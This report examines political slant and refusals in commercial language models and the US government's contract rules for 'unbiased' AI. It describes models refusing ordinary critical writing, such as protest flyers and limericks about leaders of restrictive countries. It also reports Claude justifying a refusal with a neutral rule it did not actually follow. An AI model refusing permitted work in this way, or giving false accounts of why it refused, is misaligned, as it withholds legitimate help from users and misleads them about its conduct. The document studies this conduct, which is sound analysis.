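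Bladon and Bent traced Qwen 2.5's pro-China slant to post-training. But their test covered disputes between countries, so it cannot show that refusals to discuss protests or dissidents also come from post-training.

Running a Chinese model privately removes the company's filters but leaves any censorship the model learned in training, which is one reason for US limits on government use of Chinese models. The restrictions can also affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

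### Demands in India and Turkey

Other governments have tried to control chatbots after seeing answers they disliked. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A junior technology minister said the answer broke Indian law. On March 1, the ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the Indian public. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later after the industry objected.

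Turkey went further in July 2025. After Grok produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, a court in Ankara ordered some of its content blocked and prosecutors opened an investigation. Such an order can restrict what people in one country see without changing the model anywhere else. Both governments responded to particular answers, whereas China makes companies test for forbidden answers in advance.

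### American models and foreign leaders

The Oversight Board's study mainly examined whether restrictions like these affect people in countries where they do not apply. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, sending English requests from Australia. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

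Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused these requests 34% of the time for the restrictive places and 14% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls "Claude Sonnet 4") had the largest gap, at 59% against 16%. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% against 0%, Gemini 3 Pro 30% against 1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 35% against 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

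The Board repeated each request five times. This table shows how many times three of the models refused to write a flyer against a named leader:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
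| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude sometimes justified these refusals with a rule it did not follow. It told the user asking about Erdogan that it could not create protest materials about any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump. The Oversight Board rightly warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. A user who saw only the refusal would probably still believe Claude had a neutral policy.

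The evidence for a gap is fairly strong, but its size is uncertain. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the study covered only ten places. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the study shows no sign of favouring Meta, whose model had one of the clearer gaps.

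For the Fortune article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked four of the companies about the findings. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

### State media in training data

A government can also influence a foreign model without contacting its developer, by controlling much of what people publish in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

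The researchers first searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of them in the data.

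Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of them. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but not that the phrases changed the models' views.

To test that effect, the researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects and a random sample of Chinese web text had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model no longer called China an autocracy and described it as a "people's democracy". The experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause a slant,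 but a commercial model is trained on far more competing material.

Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

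The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models gave more favourable answers in that language about the country's government where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated parts of the research on 2026 models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Every model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, so using English does not avoid the slant in every model.

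Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons other than state control, including ordinary patriotism. Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment is their best evidence against this objection, because state-scripted text had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. They accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models, but a government that learned of these results would have a reason to try.

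### Why would Claude refuse to criticise Xi?

Local law is a poor explanation for the Oversight Board's results. Chinese and Thai speech laws did not bind a user in Australia, and the pattern of refusals does not closely follow the laws. Turkey punishes insults to its president, but Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer against Erdogan, Grok less than a year after a Turkish court's order against it. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for material critical of its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. A developer might still have trained a model to obey local laws and ended up with one that applies them where they don't apply. Gemini 3 Pro told one user that it could not write anything violating Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

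Caution about safety explains more. The Board's request began "There is a protest in [country]", so the flyer would apparently be handed out there. Distributing a flyer against Xi in Beijing is far more dangerous than distributing one against Trump in Washington. Most of the models were more willing to write limericks than flyers, and they were no more likely to refuse to give an opinion about a restrictive government than about a permissive one. When they advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

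The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation for American models. Four American models refused 23% of political requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Across all settings, they almost never refused to help someone express an opinion. Their refusal rate for requests to organise others was higher by about 7 percentage points when the cause was pro-government and 22 points when it was anti-government. For the Chinese models, the increases were 30 and 24 points. Concern for the user's safety fits the American pattern fairly well, but does not easily explain why Chinese models so often refuse to help organise support for the government.

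Even if caution is the cause, the result can help a repressive government. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China and cannot get help with a flyer. But its prompts placed each protest in the country concerned, so it did not test that request. If models wrote the flyer when told the protest was in Brisbane, caution would be the better explanation. If they still refused, they would be restricting criticism of Xi even where it is legal and relatively safe.

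State media in the training data probably explains little of this pattern. It affects models most strongly in its own language, and the Board asked its questions in English. American models also did not generally praise the restrictive governments. For example, Llama 4 Maverick consistently answered that users should not support these governments, usually citing human rights, but refused to write flyers against several of their leaders. Training text can still affect refusals indirectly, since a model trained on many reports of arrests in Thailand may learn to treat criticism of the Thai king as dangerous.

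Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the critical requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, although Google made both under the same laws. This suggests that the difference comes from post-training or other choices specific to each model, but outsiders can't tell whether Google intended it. The Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a foreign law has shaped an answer, a subject that US purchasing rules also address. Such disclosure would reveal deliberate changes, but a company can't disclose a restriction that its model learned by accident unless it tests for one.

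## What must a model satisfy to be sold to the US government?

To sell an LLM to a federal agency, a company has to hand over certain documents and accept contract terms on accuracy and, at some agencies, neutrality. No federal rule requires a model to reach a set score on a test of political slant. The contract terms go back to Executive Order 14319, Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI, but the offices that turned the order into contract language changed its requirements.

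### The two principles in the order

Trump applied the order only to what the government buys. He wrote in the Federal Register that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models sold to private customers work, but must not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. He cited a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which resembles the complaints about Gemini. He wrote that another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.

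Agencies may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. For example, if economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the model should report the disagreement.

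The second principle, ideological neutrality, sets two tests. LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

It is unclear how the order treats accidental slant, because "intentionally" appears only in the sentence about developers. If OpenAI never wanted GPT-5.5 to give mostly left-leaning arguments, as the model did in the Washington Post's test, then OpenAI did not intentionally encode that slant. An official could still argue that the model was not a neutral tool. But the word "manipulate" suggests a purpose, and the White House complained of "top-down" bias in the Action Plan it released the same day, so the better reading is probably that only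 deliberate slant counts. That reading is much harder to enforce, because an agency would need evidence of what the developer wanted.

The exception covers a model that writes a one-sided speech because a user asked for one. It also appears to cover a slant that the developer discloses. Trump told OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments through a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. He also told OMB to avoid demanding the model's parameters where practicable.

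xAI might therefore have a defence for the instructions that moved many of Grok's answers to the right in 2025, since it publishes Grok's system prompts. It would be a partial defence at best. The published history had a gap, few users would think to look it up, and an LLM has to be a neutral tool whatever its developer discloses. Disclosure also works less well for a slant from post-training, which leaves no readable instruction to publish.

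The order has agencies write a financial penalty into their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period and loses the contract, it must pay the decommissioning costs. The order does not define these costs, but they would presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems. Nobody outside the government can use the order to sue an agency, even over a slanted answer from a federal chatbot. Enforcement therefore depends entirely on the agencies, whose leaders may favor the slant.

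### OMB's instructions to agencies

Trump gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memo restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

The memo covers every LLM that an agency buys, however the agency plans to use or modify it. It exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, weapons and command systems but leaves out routine administration such as payroll. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to the exempt systems where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply the memo to AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork, or to LLMs they get under a free open-source licence, though they should check those LLMs before using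 them.

The requirements are looser for image generators, even though the order's first example was about pictures. The order's principles apply to LLMs, and OMB told agencies to use the memo only "where practicable" when they buy tools that generate images or voices.

For each LLM, an agency has to request four things from the vendor:

- **An acceptable use policy**, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product.
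- **A model, system or data card**, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test results.
- **Resources for users**, such as tutorials or developer guides.
- **A way to give feedback** on outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers. None of the four items has to include a test for political slant, so a vendor could supply them all without having run one. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* accurately describes the guidance as relatively limited, because it doesn't rule out any particular model and mostly requires vendors to provide information.

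An agency that wants more assurance can also ask how training affected the accuracy of answers, what the system prompt tells the model to do when evidence is contradictory or open to interpretation, and which outputs the filters block. It can request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask what instructions, filters or extra training the vendor added. Vought suggested that models the public uses may need this closer look, which would make America.gov a candidate. He also said that neutrality matters less for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

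Two items on the longer list concern censorship by other governments. An agency can ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". A company that had trained a model to pass China's security assessment would have to disclose this if asked. Read literally, the phrase also includes American states, so a change made to satisfy a California law would count. The question would probably not uncover the refusals to criticise Xi Jinping that the Oversight Board found in American models, because there is no sign that a regulation caused them.

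Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The label helps an agency justify ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose the vendor to a fraud claim, a risk that is one of the industry's main complaints.

The memo applied to new purchases immediately. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for their staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, they should also add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB renews it. The executive order has no end date, so agencies would still have to follow the principles after that, but without common instructions.

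### Three versions of one clause

Many other agencies buy through contracts that GSA negotiates, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of commercial products. A clause in those contracts can therefore apply to purchases across much of the government. GSA published drafts of an AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026. It issued the final text at the end of September, effective October 19.

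| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any AI capability | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products | LLM products the government buys, including document tools |
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Factual answers | Must be truthful | Must be truthful | Must aim for accuracy and objectivity |
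| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | No "ideological dogmas" of any kind | Mostly gone |
| Refusals under vendor policy | Barred | No bar | No bar reported |
| Government tests | At any time, with secret methods | At any time, with methods disclosed only if the results lead to a penalty | Right to test kept |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped at a percentage that each contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

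GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the executive order in one respect. It barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs but omitted the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or the developer discloses. The omission would have made little difference to a user who asked for a partisan speech, since the judgment would be the user's, not the contractor's. It would have mattered more to a developer that openly published a slanted system prompt, because disclosure would no longer have been a defence.

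GSA also wanted a licence to use each model for "any lawful Government purpose". Under its draft clause, a model "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies. In January, the Defense Department had similarly sought contract terms permitting "any lawful use", and models free from "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). GSA's draft came after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

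The ban on refusals would have been hard to apply because a model learns many of its refusals in post-training, and GSA added that it did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its parameters. A model might still have declined a request after its vendor removed its filters and rewrote its system prompt.

GSA published the second draft on June 17 as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until August 3. The draft dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that it also dropped the reference to DEI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that an agency now had to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract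 for cause.

On bias, however, the June draft was tougher. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a contractor now had to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts to comply. The draft also listed ways a contractor might introduce a slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. Pullin and colleagues think this made the ban harder to evade. The list left less room to argue that a hidden instruction was outside the rule, but the draft kept the word "intentionally", so someone would still have had to prove intent.

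*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final text, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The text still requires reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions, prioritises "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledges uncertainty. This requirement omits the order's words "truthful" and "historical" (before "accuracy"), but neither change is likely to affect many answers.

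GSA kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. The government may now suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas in June it could do so only until the contractor had dealt with a performance problem.

The right to suspend could affect vendors more than the penalty does. A vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order, so one that loses a $2 million order for cause owes at most $500,000. An agency can suspend a model without proving a breach, so it could stop a faulty model quickly or punish a company for answers that officials dislike. Such punishment would raise constitutional questions.

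GSA issued the text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations without formal rulemaking first. Wiley (2026), in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, reported that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. The wording could change again, because a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is due to follow. GSA has given no dates for it.

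### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

Other agencies have kept the neutrality requirement that GSA mostly removed. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, came out on May 8, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. It includes a ready-made clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase. The clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the policy to research.

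The Energy Department defines neutrality by what the model does. By default, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" a party, an ideology or a viewpoint. The clause is stricter than the executive order in two respects. It states this ban without mentioning intent, so a slant the developer never wanted could still break it. It also makes no exception for a slant just because the developer discloses it, although a model may take a side when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

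The contractor must test for slant, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and check every year that the model still complies. If the department finds material bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. A contractor that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work, have parts of the system suspended, get a poor performance record that hurts future bids, or lose the contract. The contractor must also include the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors at every level.

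The required tests cover "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", which includes the older concern with unfair treatment of groups. In a case like the invented surgeons, a contractor might therefore have to report a demographic bias that the executive order seems to discourage the contractor from correcting. The clause doesn't specify which concern takes priority.

The Pentagon acted last, in a memo dated October 20, 2026. Its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that the White House's requirements were mandatory and gave them three templates. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the first as a form on which the office that needs the model chooses how much information to demand. The second lists the documents bidders must supply, and the third provides contract language. Each part of the department can adapt the wording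 to its own purchase and level of risk, so two military offices could buy the same model on different terms.

### Is the GSA clause enough by itself?

OMB requires every agency that buys an LLM to include contract terms "addressing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles". The final GSA clause covers most of the truth-seeking principle but requires only reasonable effort. On neutrality, it gives the government the right to test for ideological content and to be told about increases in bias. According to Will, however, it no longer forbids the contractor to build in a partisan slant.

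GSA could reply that "addressing compliance" is a loose phrase, that the order told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive, and that a right to test for ideological content does address neutrality. This is reasonable, but if the contract does not promise neutrality, an agency whose test finds a slant will struggle to show a breach. It can suspend the model, but it would have difficulty ending the contract for cause and charging decommissioning costs, which Trump wanted the terms to allow.

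An agency that relied on the GSA clause alone would therefore probably not meet the OMB memo's requirements. It could add its own terms to the order, and the Pentagon's templates offer suitable language. It would also have to request OMB's four kinds of information when it invites bids, since OMB requires that request in the solicitation.

The Energy Department's clause, by contrast, keeps both principles and several penalties but omits decommissioning costs, which the order requires each contract to charge to the vendor. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Energy Department may therefore promise neutrality only to the Energy Department and be liable for decommissioning costs only under its GSA contract.

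### What vendors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Robles (2026), in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, had already found in July that contractors saw progress but wanted more changes. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the draft and argued that GSA had no authority to write a rule for the whole government.

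**No model is always right.** The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that LLMs are inherently probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that their answers are accurate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made the same objection to the words "must be truthful". A model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly still gives 1,000 wrong answers in a million, and under the June wording an agency could have called each one a violation. A sensible contracting officer would not have done so, but companies have to account for the risk that another would. GSA largely accepted this objection by requiring only reasonable efforts.

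The Coalition also called terms such as "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and asked for objective criteria or an established test. GSA removed most of the neutrality language instead of defining it. That solved the vendors' problem but left the government without a standard. Paired-prompt tests can measure some parts of neutrality, such as whether a model refuses one side more often, so GSA could have defined at least those parts.

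The Business Software Alliance went further and argued that the June draft contradicted itself, because it told contractors to reduce bias while the neutrality principle seemed to stop them from filtering outputs. This argument is less convincing, because the draft barred contractors from intentionally building in partisan judgments, which a filter that treats both sides alike does not do.

The government planned to test models with its own secret benchmarks and to reveal them only if it penalised a contractor over the results. The Business Software Alliance objected that companies cannot build a product to an unknown specification. It asked for public benchmarks, advance notice and limits on how often agencies could test. It also pointed out that many contractors lack the tools to let the government run automated tests on their systems.

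The government has good reason to keep its test prompts secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but it has much less reason to hide its methods. GSA could publish the topics, the scoring rules and the number of prompts. Contractors would then know what counted as a failure, and outsiders could check whether the test was large enough to tell a slant from chance. For example, if a model tested on 100 pairs of prompts refused 12 from one side and 4 from the other, the gap would be weak grounds for ending a contract. GSA kept its right to test models in the final clause, including for any "other factors determined by the Government".

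**Companies that do not control the model.** A typical sale may involve several companies. Suppose an agency buys a document tool from a reseller. A software firm made the tool, which sends each request to an OpenAI model. The reseller signs the contract, but only OpenAI can retrain the model.

The March draft made the reseller responsible for everyone else's compliance. The June draft used flowdown, in which a contractor must pass some of its own duties on to its subcontractors. It divided suppliers into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gave each a separate list of duties. The reseller could either write those duties into its contracts with the other companies or have each company sign a statement that it complied.

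The Coalition replied that neither route was realistic, because large AI companies do not negotiate their standard terms or sign statements for individual customers. It suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the main developers and publish a list of approved models. This seems the most practical proposal in the comments, since GSA has far more bargaining power than a small reseller and would only need to negotiate with each developer once. Three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, had also objected in a June letter to GSA that contractors would be liable for AI companies with no direct link to the government.

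Publishers of open-weight models complained instead that they may never learn a federal contractor is using their model, because anyone can download it. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties on these publishers unworkable. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA mostly adopted Andrews's approach. Under the final clause, contractors must pass requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia would therefore have no duties merely because a contractor downloaded one of its models and ran it privately. Contractors also don't have to pass on the rules about foreign control to developers of fully open models, who publish the code and training data as well as the parameters. This exception doesn't cover developers who publish only the parameters. The distinction is defensible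 because a hidden slant or a foreign government's restrictions are much harder to trace without the training data.

The change helps less with the reseller in the example. Requests to the document tool still pass through OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI handles government data and the reseller still needs OpenAI's agreement. On Wiley's reading, the final clause softens the reseller's own duty by requiring a contractor to use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its subcontractors. Will describes the same change as a stricter standard than due diligence. Contractors may not know which reading is right until an agency or a court applies the clause.

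Vendors also overstated how powerless they are. The Business Software Alliance wrote that companies providing LLM systems have "no capacity to change LLM performance". But when the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted, and any company that controls the system prompt can give that instruction. The company cannot remove everything a model learned in training, so a fair rule would hold it responsible for its own instructions, documents and filters. The Coalition proposed a similar rule, under which a contractor would pay only when its own configuration, action or omission contributed to the problem.

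The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The Business Software Alliance objected that GSA's June draft exposed contractors to this liability over principles that nobody had clearly defined.

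Suppose a vendor promises that its model is neutral by default. Its own tests later show that the model refuses conservative requests three times as often as liberal ones, but the vendor keeps sending invoices without telling the agency about the results. A former employee could argue that each invoice was a false claim. To win, the employee would have to show that the broken promise was material, meaning it would have mattered to the government's decision to pay.

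OMB's instruction to label the requirements as material would help the employee's case, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is not decisive. The Court also held that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. This may protect vendors for now, because newspapers and researchers have reported left-leaning answers from leading models. An agency that reads those reports and keeps paying weakens any later claim that neutrality was essential.

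The risk of a fraud claim is probably greatest under the Energy Department's clause, in which the contractor agrees that compliance is a condition of payment and promises to achieve a result as well as to make an effort. A claim would be much harder to prove under GSA's final text, because the plaintiff would have to show that the vendor knew it had not made reasonable efforts.

**What the clause covers.** GSA gave the vendors only part of what they wanted. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, the final clause exempts AI that a contractor uses internally and that the government neither receives nor uses. But the Coalition and the Business Software Alliance had also asked GSA to exclude AI features in ordinary commercial software, and the final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. Including them is the right choice for addressing slant, because an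 official is at least as likely to summarise public comments with an assistant inside a word processor as with a separate chatbot.

*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) confirms that the final language includes changes industry groups had requested. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found some of the earlier critics relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

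### Has anyone enforced the rules?

Coverage of the final GSA clause and the Pentagon's memo mentions no case of an agency ending a contract, withholding payment or sending a decommissioning bill because a model was biased. No published results from government tests of ideological slant have come to light either. The clause and the Pentagon's templates have been in use only since October, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about how strictly agencies will apply them.

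Agencies could also enforce the rules without anyone outside noticing. A contracting officer might ask a vendor to change its system prompt without issuing a formal notice, or might choose another supplier after reading the vendor's documents. GSA's June draft did not require the government to publish its test results. OMB told agencies to collect reports from their own staff, which would probably be the earliest sign of how often federal users think a model has broken the principles, but it did not require agencies to publish those reports either.

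## Can a model be truthful and neutral at once, and what brings it closer?

The 2025 order on "woke" AI requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and neutral. Whether a model can be both depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of neutrality

A model might be considered neutral if it treats mirrored requests alike, or if it voices no opinion of its own. Some people want it to present each view in proportion to public support, and others in proportion to support among experts. The table applies these rules to two questions that divide Americans by party.

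| Rule | Should abortion be legal? | Are people the main cause of climate change? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat mirrored requests alike | Equally good essays for and against | Equally good essays for and against, despite lopsided evidence |
| Voice no opinion | Arguments on each side, no verdict | Arguments on each side, no verdict, despite strong evidence |
| Follow public support | Somewhat more space for "yes" | Somewhat more space for "yes" |
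| Follow expert support | No obvious experts to follow | A clear "yes", with the remaining uncertainties |

The first two rules suit the abortion question, which depends mainly on values such as bodily autonomy and the moral status of a fetus. The other two are harder to defend. In American polls, roughly six in ten people want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, so a model that followed public opinion would give that side about 60% of its answer. That split would reflect public opinion accurately, but a popular argument isn't necessarily a better one, and the model would have to answer differently in each country. Doctors can report how often a procedure causes complications, but no profession has the authority to decide when a fetus acquires rights.

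The expert rule works best for climate change, because the question is factual and climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the answer. Only about 50% to 60% of Americans accept that answer, depending on the poll, so a model that followed public opinion would split its response much as it did for abortion, even though evidence can settle only the climate question. Treating mirrored requests equally is reasonable when a student wants a sceptical speech for a debate, but it misleads a user who wants to know what is true.

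The most workable standard is probably for a model to follow the evidence on questions of fact and, on questions of value, to help each side equally without giving a verdict. This roughly matches the order's two principles, but many policy questions involve both facts and values. Whether the United States should tax carbon depends on how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and on how much people today owe to people born later. A model can answer the first part plainly and leave the second open, but it still has to choose which costs and benefits to mention.

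### Where truth and neutrality agree, and where they collide

When a model summarises a document, truthfulness and neutrality usually go together. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open-weight models summarise transcripts of 100 videos of proceedings in Congress. A larger model scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for neutrality and factual accuracy. When the instructions contained partisan phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values", the neutrality score of Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from 4.66 to between 1.1 and 1.3, and its accuracy score fell from 4.87 to about 1.9. A partisan summary tends to distort what the other side said, which makes it less accurate. But the larger model graded both qualities, and it may have marked obviously partisan summaries down on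 both.

Truthfulness and neutrality conflict when one party disputes something that the evidence supports. If a model added fringe objections to its answer on climate change until the two sides looked equal, it would misinform the reader. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this "false balance" among 38 techniques of political manipulation because it gives a fringe view undue legitimacy. A definition of neutrality can therefore limit how much balance it requires. Someone still has to decide which views are fringe, and the parties may disagree about that too.

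Questions based on a false premise cause the same difficulty. If a user asks why most climate scientists doubt that people are warming the planet, accepting the premise would be agreeable but wrong, and correcting it will annoy one party's supporters more than the other's. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises in August 2026.

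### Is full neutrality impossible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no answer is politically neutral. A moderate view is also a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral either, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and outsiders cannot fully know what its makers intended.

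They also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. Models learn from text and ratings that are already slanted. A model also picks its words partly at random, so one that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight ways to approximate it:

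- **In a single answer**, a model can refuse, offer related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label it as a side.
- **Across all of a model's answers**, a developer can make it treat every user and topic alike, have it mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases.
- **Across the market**, people can choose among models with different slants.

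Every option has drawbacks. A refusal could keep members of a minority group from learning their legal rights. Presenting every view makes answers long and can make weak arguments seem stronger, while mirroring users' politics can reinforce what they already believe. Labelling a model's bias doesn't remove it, and in the earlier experiment with volunteer "mayors", people who recognised a chatbot's bias did not appear to resist it any better.

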